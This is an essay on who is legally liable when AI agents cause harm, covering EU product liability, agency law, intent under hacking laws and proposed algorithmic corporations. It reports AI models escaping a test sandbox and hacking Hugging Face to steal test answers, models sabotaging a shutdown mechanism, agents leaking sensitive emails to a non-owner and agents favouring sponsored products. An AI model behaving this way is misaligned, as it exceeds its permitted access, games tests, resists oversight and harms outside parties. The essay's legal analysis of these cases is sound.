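The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two people injured by similar agents could have different rights. EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven that had taken initial steps and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. A directive binds governments, and someone who sues a private company normally has to rely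 on national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may temporarily have weaker claims.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognises, including some that product liability leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

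### The system as a tool or voice of the business

A business can be liable for what its AI system does even if the system isn't a defective product, because a court may treat the system's output as the business's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the mistaken discount, the tribunal held that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) thinks the case could set a precedent that companies owe a duty of care for their chatbots' performance. The precedent would be modest, since the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

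Schneier also describes a June 2026 German ruling on the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and held Google liable, calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Courts have generally treated ordinary search engines as a way to find other people's words. Google's summaries rewrite those words, which Schneier considers closer to what a newspaper does.

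If the ruling stands, it could be expensive. Schneier estimates 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower. Most of the errors are harmless, but at that rate, if even one in a million damaged someone's reputation, there would be more than a thousand such cases a day.

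As Schneier describes them, neither decision depended on whether the system pursued goals. The result should have been the same if an employee or a simple script had written the text. The tool treatment is therefore easy to apply, but it can be hard on a small business that bought a chatbot it could not inspect. The business has to pay its customer first and then try to recover the money from the developer, whose contract may rule this out.

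### The system as something like an agent in law

Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company can't escape a contract just because software rather than a person agreed to it. DeMott points out that a program can't be a legal agent, because it isn't a person. Courts would therefore have to apply the rules of agency by analogy.

They would mainly borrow the idea of authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a principal gives an agent actual authority by permitting it to act, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. For an AI agent, the evidence would include its instructions, passwords and access, and how the company presented it to customers. These rules are most useful for a system with some discretion, because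 they separate the choices a principal has authorised from the ones it hasn't.

Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because a program made it without human review, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Courts have to decide whether the action is attributable to that person.

Scholars of agency law and AI are often more cautious than Schneier. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents. People have had similar problems with human agents for centuries, and Kolt uses agency law and economics to identify them. The usual solutions are to reward good work, monitor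 the agent and punish breaches. Kolt doubts these will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl think that applying agency law directly to AI agents isn't the best way to manage them. Instead, they use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering solutions. An AI agent often deals with a shop or bank through an API, an interface that accepts only certain kinds of request. A shop can therefore make an unauthorised order impossible, which may work better than threatening to punish the agent afterwards. Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train agents with both in mind.

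In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit to use the word "agent" about an AI company, the alleged agent is Workday itself, which can pay damages, and not its software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent under anti-discrimination law because they had given it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

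### Can software fill the role?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law doesn't fit AI agents, because it assumes one principal and one agent, whereas several parties shape what an AI agent does. One company may train the model, another may run it and a third may build the application around it. The user can't see or change most of their decisions. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agents also have employers and intermediaries, but a developer shapes the AI agent's reasoning itself. This is a strong reason to doubt that the agent will be loyal to its user, but a weaker reason to think that courts couldn't identify a principal, since they could ask on whose behalf the agent made a particular purchase.

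Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In *Agents of Chaos*, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner claimed the matter was urgent. Human agents also take bribes and make mistakes, so these failures alone don't make the comparison useless. But clients can't recover money from a program, as they might by suing a dishonest broker.

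They also argue that liability can't deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Fines might influence a system that pursued profit, but only if it had money to lose. This is a convincing argument against making the software liable, but it doesn't rule out deterring the companies behind it, which have money and can change the software. Cheong and colleagues reply that it is hard to trace harm through so many companies, and that the rule holding employers liable for their employees' actions doesn't fit AI. The EU directive reduces the tracing problem where it applies, because a victim can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies and leave them to divide the cost.

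### A purchasing agent that overspends

Suppose a company that runs a café uses an AI agent to order supplies and tells it to spend no more than €1,000 on coffee. The agent finds a large discount for bulk orders and buys €12,000 of coffee from a wholesaler, which delivers it and asks for payment.

If the agent is a product, the café can't recover anything from the developer under the EU directive, because the café is a company and has lost only money. It might have a claim under its contract or national negligence law, but contracts often put such losses on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

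The result could be different if the agent caused physical damage. Suppose a man asks it to order a new hose for his gas cooker. It orders a cheaper one made for a different type of gas, and the hose leaks and starts a fire in his kitchen. The developer would have to pay for the damage if the agent was less safe than the public has a right to expect, even if the developer had been careful.

If the agent is a tool, the order is the café's own, and the café has to pay the wholesaler, just as it would if an employee had typed an extra digit into an order form. It might not have to pay if the wholesaler knew the order was a mistake, because courts don't usually let a seller take advantage of an error it has noticed.

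If the agent is like an agent in law, it had actual authority to spend only €1,000. The café still has to pay if it gave the agent apparent authority, for instance by connecting it to a trade account with a €15,000 limit. If the café had told the wholesaler about the €1,000 limit, the café doesn't have to pay, and the wholesaler bears the loss. But if the café learns what happened and serves the coffee to its customers anyway, a court would probably find that it has accepted the purchase.

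| Treatment | Circumstances | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The café loses only money | The café, unless its contract or another law helps |
| Product | The wrong hose burns a private kitchen | The developer, if the agent was defective |
| Tool | The wholesaler doesn't notice a mistake | The café |
| Agent in law | The trade account suggests authority to spend €12,000 | The café |
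| Agent in law | The wholesaler knows about the €1,000 limit | The wholesaler |

If the agent were human, the café could sue the agent for disobeying, and a wholesaler that couldn't enforce the order could usually sue the agent for claiming authority it didn't have. Neither claim is any use against software. Treating the software as an agent therefore divides losses between the café and the wholesaler, but doesn't make the developer liable unless a court allows these claims to be brought against the developer instead.

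Who pays also affects who takes precautions. Suppose the agent overspends on one order in 2,000, by an average of €5,000. That works out to €2.50 per order. A spending limit costs 10 cents per order and prevents 90% of these losses, or €2.25 per order. Whoever bears the losses has good reason to pay for the limit. If the developer could add the limit most cheaply but its contract makes the café bear the losses, the developer has less reason to add it unless customers demand it.

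### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In 2025 California enacted Assembly Bill 316. Baker McKenzie explains that the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and how far other people were at fault.

The law rules out the argument that Air Canada tried, but the café would still have to prove its case if it sued the developer in California. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had made its own decision, but it could say that the café had switched off the spending limit, or that no reasonable developer would have expected such an order. The developer could therefore still use the facts about how independently the agent acted, as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

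### The federal position in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that holding creators liable is the best guarantee of safety. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

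This approach depends on existing law making someone liable, and legal experts doubt that it always will. It is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be liable, and the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no one would be liable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in December, especially for model developers.

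Two proposals in Congress would fill parts of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Does the degree of agency change who pays?

Suppose the café had instead used a simple script that reorders coffee when stocks run low, and it ordered €12,000 of coffee because the developer's programmer had mistyped a number. The script has much less agency than the AI agent that went looking for a discount, but the main legal results are the same. The café has no claim under the EU directive in either case. If the court treats the system as a tool, the café pays in both cases. If the court applies the rules on authority, the outcome depends on what the café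 told the wholesaler, not on how the system chose its order.

The two cases differ if the café sues the developer for negligence. With the script, the café can point to the wrong number, which is good evidence of carelessness. The AI agent may contain no such obvious mistake, so the café must show that the developer should have foreseen overspending and could have prevented it. If the developer's tests found overspending in one purchase out of 200, the café has a strong case, even though nobody predicted this particular order. If thorough tests found none, the café may lose. More agency can therefore change who pays by changing what the developer could foresee and control.

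An agent's independence doesn't always help its developer. A company that advertises an agent as able to work alone for days has more reason to expect surprises, and a court could reasonably expect it to build in firmer limits. Under the EU directive, a product's ability to learn is a factor in whether it counts as safe enough, so a developer may need to do more to make a learning agent safe than a fixed script. A rule like Trahan's would make the developer's care irrelevant. If it covered financial losses, the developer would pay for those caused by either the script or the agent, and the agent's independence would matter mainly to an insurer estimating how often the agent would overspend.

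## What happens when the law requires intent

A café whose AI agent orders too much coffee can sue the developer for negligence without proving that anyone intended the agent to overspend. Most serious crimes, and some civil wrongs, require more than carelessness. A prosecutor usually has to prove that the defendant did something forbidden and had a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). An AI agent can do something forbidden without any person having that state of mind.

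### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

American criminal law commonly distinguishes four kinds of fault. Suppose a hospital clerk clicks a link and opens a confidential record she has no permission to see. She acts purposely if she wants to read the record. She acts knowingly if she is practically certain the link will open it, even if she only wants to check that the link works. She is reckless if she realises there is a serious risk of opening such a record and clicks anyway. She is negligent if the risk never occurs to her but would have occurred to a careful clerk.

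The patient loses the same privacy in every case, but the clerk's state of mind matters because it affects how much blame she deserves, and because a law that ignored it would criminalize clicking on the wrong thing by mistake.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that AI systems leave a gap in this part of the law. A program can carry out a criminal act, such as entering a protected computer, but they think it can't have a guilty mind because it isn't sentient. The gap would exist even if a guilty mind didn't require sentience. On List's account, a system that feels nothing could still have intentions, but a prosecutor couldn't charge it because it isn't a legal person.

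Courts can convict companies, normally by attributing to them what their employees intended or knew. If an employee breaks into a rival's computers for the company's benefit, the employee's intent can count as the company's. But when a program does this and no employee knew, there is no human intent to attribute. Prosecutors may then charge the person closest to the incident. Mukherjee and Chang recount that after a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

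### The July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they were trying to get the hidden answers to the test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

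Headline writers said that OpenAI's agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that it hadn't, because it did what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. They disagree less than they seem to, because Woodward is referring to the goal OpenAI set, while Hobbhahn is referring to how the agent pursued it.

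Whether the models had some further goal of their own is a separate question, and the accounts of agency would look for different evidence.

| Account of agency | What an investigator would need to know | Evidence that it did what it was asked | Evidence that it went rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency as what best predicts behaviour | Which goal best predicts what the models do across many tests | Wanting a high score predicts it best | Wanting to enter outside systems predicts it best |
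| Agency as sensitivity to consequences | What the models do when leaving can't raise their score | They stay | They leave anyway |
| Agency as a profile of capacities | Whether the models could recognise a limit and act on it | They didn't recognise that the entry was forbidden | They recognised it and went ahead |
| Goals borrowed from people | What the testers wanted | A high score by any means | An honest measurement, which stolen answers would spoil |

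To help with the first two rows, researchers could leave the answers in plain view inside a sealed copy of the test environment. Models whose only goal was a high score would then have no reason to look for a way out. The result might differ between models because, in Levine's account, hundreds of agents took up another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face. Many of them may have been doing what that agent asked.

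Under either reading, human intent is still missing. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the intrusion if the models went rogue, and if the models did what they were asked, people had asked for a high score, not for entry to Hugging Face. Which reading is right matters more for what the developer could foresee, because a developer that knows its models will take almost any route to a high score has good reason to expect some of those routes to be illegal.

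### Intentional access under American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Two of its offences require intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. One also requires obtaining information, and the other requires recklessly causing damage as a result of the access.

Cohen and colleagues think the second offence could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards, sets it to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it some connection to the outside world. But although the offence covers damage caused recklessly, the access must be intentional, so carelessly letting a model escape would not be enough.

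The precedents they cite have the same limitation. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche had chosen to send the update, so both intended the access, if not the harm, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test.

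The Justice Department also tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he wouldn't be looking at a CFAA charge under the present law. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out how odd this is, saying that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession.

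Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that the excuse of ignorance works only once. After several such incidents, a company knows what its models can do, so a further intrusion is at least "knowing". This is persuasive as an argument that the company knew of the risk, but less so as an argument that it knew any particular intrusion would happen. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose, for illustration, that this happened in 80 of a million test runs. At that rate of one in 12,500, the company couldn't know that a given run would go wrong, but it could be practically certain that another million runs would produce at least one failure. A construction firm can be equally certain that somebody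 will get hurt on one of its many sites, and courts don't ordinarily treat the firm as having knowingly injured that person.

### "Knowingly" in California and intent in Britain

California's hacking law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under this law. Its central claim is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

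LASST relies on California's bar on the autonomy defence, but it still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The Attorney General's complaint more cautiously alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign suggests knowledge or recklessness, while missing one suggests negligence, so evidence about who read which warning could decide LASST's claim.

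Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises the same difficulty. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but again only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the intent required by section 1 appears to be absent. It identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be a crime. Such an offence would depend on what the developer knew or should have known about the risk, so a court wouldn't have to determine the model's intent.

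### Why negligence is easier to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused damage, but doesn't have to prove intent. The claimant also only has to show that the case is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an unmonitored security test has a 2% chance of an escape that would cause $10 million of damage, and monitoring would cost $50,000 and prevent every escape. The expected loss is $200,000, so a laboratory that skipped the monitoring would be negligent. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $10,000 and the formula wouldn't require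 the monitoring.

Experts have already commented on OpenAI's standard of care. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI said it had added, should be standard. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, called the testing "totally normal" but thought OpenAI should probably have isolated it completely. OpenAI could argue that it followed industry custom, which would help its case but not settle it. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

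Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies defend against accusations of recklessness by recording why they lowered a safeguard, who approved the decision and how they expected to contain the model. This record helps only if the precautions were adequate. Otherwise it could hurt the company, since a memo that identifies a danger proves that somebody knew about it.

Negligence claims have limits too. Hugging Face reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The damages for that may be small, and courts often restrict claims for purely financial loss. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of the Act, so they would again have to prove intentional access. Hawthorne raises a more basic doubt in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the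 risk that agents will harm outsiders.

### What regulators have done

In June 2026, before the intrusions, President Trump signed an order telling the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order doesn't remove the need to prove intent.

State officials have relied on investigations and civil law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether inadequate safeguards had contributed to the incident, according to Slashdot's *Alabama Launches Investigation Into OpenAI's Hack of Hugging Face* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in September and sued on 16 November. In his complaint, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing.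 Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, but if the court counted a million misled users separately, the fine would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces.

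Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of attacks and other losses of control.

### Objective standards of care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which have no intentions. They propose that courts apply objective standards, as they already do in much of the law. Courts can treat an actor as having intended what a reasonable person would have intended, or simply require reasonable conduct. Since a program can't pay damages or obey a court, the people and companies that build and use it have to meet the standard.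 Ayres and Balkin hold that people who replace a human agent with software should owe no less care than before.

Applying this approach to what happened in July means comparing each company's isolation and monitoring with what a reasonable laboratory would have done. Anthropic's misconfiguration is a familiar kind of mistake, and a court could assess it much as it would assess a door left unlocked. The approach still works if Ayres and Balkin are wrong that AI systems lack intentions, because it doesn't use the system's intentions as evidence.

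Treating OpenAI as though it had intended the intrusion works much less well for crimes, because it would let a court punish the company's managers for something they neither wanted nor expected. A legislature could create an offence based on gross carelessness, but a judge can't properly treat gross carelessness as enough under a law that uses the word "intentionally".

### The system's behaviour as evidence about people

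Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" makes more use of what the system did. They would have courts examine three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault:

- **Goal-directedness** is evidence of what its makers intended. A system rewarded for evading copyright protection suggests that they wanted infringement.
- **Predictive processing**, its capacity to anticipate outcomes, is evidence of what they could have foreseen. If its logs warned of a danger, they should have known.
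- **Safety architecture** is evidence of how much care they took.

A court would place these findings on a causal graph of people, companies and AI systems, and give more weight to the arrows with stronger evidence of fault. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the system to the people behind it and never treats the system as a person.

In the July case, the answer depends heavily on which feature a court examines. OpenAI set its models a hacking test, but that is poor evidence that it wanted them to hack Hugging Face. Mukherjee and Chang say that a broad aim such as maximising engagement "at all costs" points to recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent, and a high test score is a similar aim. The models' logs might show that they planned the intrusion beforehand. That would support a finding that OpenAI should have known,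 but not that it did know, and the Justice Department's guidance calls for actual knowledge. In Anthropic's case, the logs may be weaker evidence of foresight, because models told they had no internet access could have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The main evidence there would be the misconfiguration.

Mukherjee and Chang also describe a system's goals as the encoded will of its creators. That description fits a pricing program with a written objective better than it fits a language model. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes collected useless keys, but it would be a mistake to infer that its developers wanted keys. A court would need evidence about a model's training and instructions before attributing the model's apparent goal to a person.

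### Functional equivalence

In a companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) call an AI system's agency fluid if its behaviour is partly random, develops through interaction with its user and adapts to new contexts. When a person and such a system produce something together, it may be practically impossible to say who was responsible for which part. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law should then treat the two contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities. For accidents, this would mean replacing the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes, under which a company or fund pays whether or not anyone was careless.

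The July intrusions don't clearly meet the condition. According to the companies' accounts, people chose the test, the safeguards and the connections, and the models chose to enter other organisations' systems. The case for strict liability is better if it rests on Hawthorne's doubt about whether care is enough. Suppose a laboratory isolates its models thoroughly and monitors every step, but one still escapes in a way no expert could have predicted and does $2 million of damage. The victim bears the loss under Ayres and Balkin's reasonable-care standard and under operational agency, which assigns no fault for unforeseeable behaviour. Strict liability would make the laboratory pay.

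Mukherjee and Chang present equivalence as a practical default and deny that it implies moral parity. They don't go as far as replacing "AI agent" with "employee", as Ohm does, which would turn the intrusion into a crime. A no-fault scheme doesn't require that step, because it compensates victims without finding anybody guilty.

### What a court decision would settle

A ruling in LASST's case could decide whether a company "knowingly" causes access when it knows that its agents are out of control but not where they will go. If general knowledge is enough, every laboratory with earlier incidents is exposed to liability. If the company must know about the particular intrusion, laboratories that monitor less may be safer from liability. Courts can reduce the incentive to monitor less by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as they do in other areas of law. But a trial judge's decision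 wouldn't bind other judges, and even an appeal would settle only the meaning of California's law.

Bonta could win his case without a ruling on intent. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI misled the public and whether its testing was a nuisance. An order to change that testing might do more to prevent another intrusion than a conviction would. Only a case under the CFAA could establish whether a company can intentionally access a computer through an agent that nobody directed to that computer. In August, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A settlement in any of these cases would leave its legal questions open.

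## Which thing is the agent, and whether it should have legal standing

The lawsuits over the July 2026 intrusions refer to hundreds of agents, but they may have been copies of a few models working towards the same result. Someone could count them as hundreds of agents, a few, or one. Calling an AI system an agent requires drawing a boundary between that system and everything else, and moving the boundary can change which agent performed an action.

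### One task, five answers

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with some small open-source models that probe nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell this person that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, because some AI entered default passwords. The records show that an agent with the assistant's name approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running that agent, and the small models no longer exist.

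| What counts as the agent | Who used the contractor's network | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The assistant's model, wherever it runs | Copies doing unrelated work for other people share the blame |
| One running instance | The copy that approved the connection | It may have existed for only a few minutes |
| The model with its tools and memory | The household's assistant, including its stored instructions and permissions | Other companies' models did part of the work |
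| The cooperating group | Every AI that worked on the connection | Some of them only measured its speed |
| The system together with its developer | The assistant and the company that trained its model | Several developers' models took part |

The best boundary depends partly on what the investigator wants to do. If every copy of the model would have entered the passwords, the developer needs to change the weights. If a misleading note in the household assistant's memory caused the mistake, deleting the note may be enough.

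The accounts of agency also imply different boundaries for the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the deployed system, including its tools and memory. Kenton and colleagues generally count a fixed policy as an agent only together with its training, which suggests the boundary in the last row. But their method also treats decisions that serve the same utility as belonging to a single agent, so it could count a group of copies with a shared goal as one agent.

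### Do copies share a goal?

Copies of a model can have the same weights and still want different things. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues point out that, similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help from anyone, or to provide the help itself. Suppose two copies are trying to book a hotel room for the same user, and one learns that the other has succeeded. It should stop if it only wants the user to have a room, but it has a reason to book a second one if it wants to make the booking itself.

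Experiments by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, provide a little evidence on how models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. However, the researchers also told the models that they would never run again, so the models may have been responding to a more dramatic description of shutdown.

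Even a correct count of agents may not stay correct. Over a year, a company could replace an assistant's weights, instructions and memory one at a time, until nothing remained of the system that caused some harm in January.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks check customers' identities to catch money launderers. This is difficult because some principals will hide. In one version of the internet case, a criminal gets a model to build a network of hijacked computers, and the model starts fifteen smaller models that trick the household's innocent assistant. Investigators who looked only at the assistant would blame the wrong person.

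"Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the units themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalising only the human principals would be like holding Walmart liable for an employee's killing spree without punishing the employee. Walmart may have had no way to know what the employee was planning, but the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone.

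They illustrate the difficulty using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins separately. But if both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to penalise both. Copies of an AI could resemble either pair of twins.

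### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register of its owners would provide thin identity.

Whichever AI held the A-corp's digital key could act for it and give other AIs limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A shop or bank would check these permissions against the register, and a purchase over the limit would fail. Any action that carried the A-corp's certificate would count as the A-corp's, so it couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority. A court wouldn't have to decide whether seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen.

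Thick identity is supposed to develop on its own, because AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. For example, the AI that holds the key might want to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the keyholder gave that copy full control, the money might be spent on the wrong flight. It might instead let the copy book only a car to the airport, and extend its permissions as it proved reliable. A-corps that shared control with AIs whose goals conflicted would waste their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect those that survive to behave like coherent agents.

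This argument better explains why surviving A-corps might have coherent goals than why those goals would be lawful, since an A-corp that was good at concealing the harm it did would also keep its money. The certificates also leave a gap, because a router that accepts a default password doesn't require one. The intrusion in the internet case might therefore carry no signature, and investigators would have to reconstruct it from the permissions and purchases that led up to it.

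Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A customer can refuse to deal with an unregistered AI, but a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven vehicle hits them. So Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AIs that take significant public actions to do so through an A-corp.

### Deterring something that feels nothing

A fine deters an A-corp, in theory, by taking away resources that its AIs need for their goals. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 delivers parcels by drone. A shortcut over greenhouses would save it $1,000 a month but bring a 5% chance each month of a crash that does $40,000 of damage. The expected cost is $2,000 a month, so a system that wants to keep delivering parcels has a good reason to take the longer route. It doesn't need to fear the fine or regret paying it to make this calculation.

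For a financial penalty to deter an AI system, the system has to know about the penalty, need the money later, and let the expected cost guide what it does. An A-corp that will close tomorrow has little use for the money it would save by avoiding a penalty. In tests by Shayegani and colleagues, agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway, which casts doubt on the last condition. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation of how language models respond to changing legal penalties, but responding to penalties in a simulation is probably easier than noticing a legal risk halfway through a long task.

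### When the A-corp can't pay

Now suppose the delivery A-corp has only $10,000. A crash can't cost it more than that, so the expected cost of the shortcut falls to $500 a month, which is less than the $1,000 it saves. The A-corp has a reason to take the risk, and if a drone crashes, the greenhouse owner recovers only a quarter of the loss.

Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability, under which the human owners normally lose no more than they have invested. They argue that it would encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing anonymous agents, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented wouldn't deter it. The second argument leaves out the owner's choice about whether to use the agent at all. An owner who couldn't have prevented a particular crash could still have decided that drone deliveries weren't worth the risk. Compensation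 also matters to the victim, whether or not it deters anyone.

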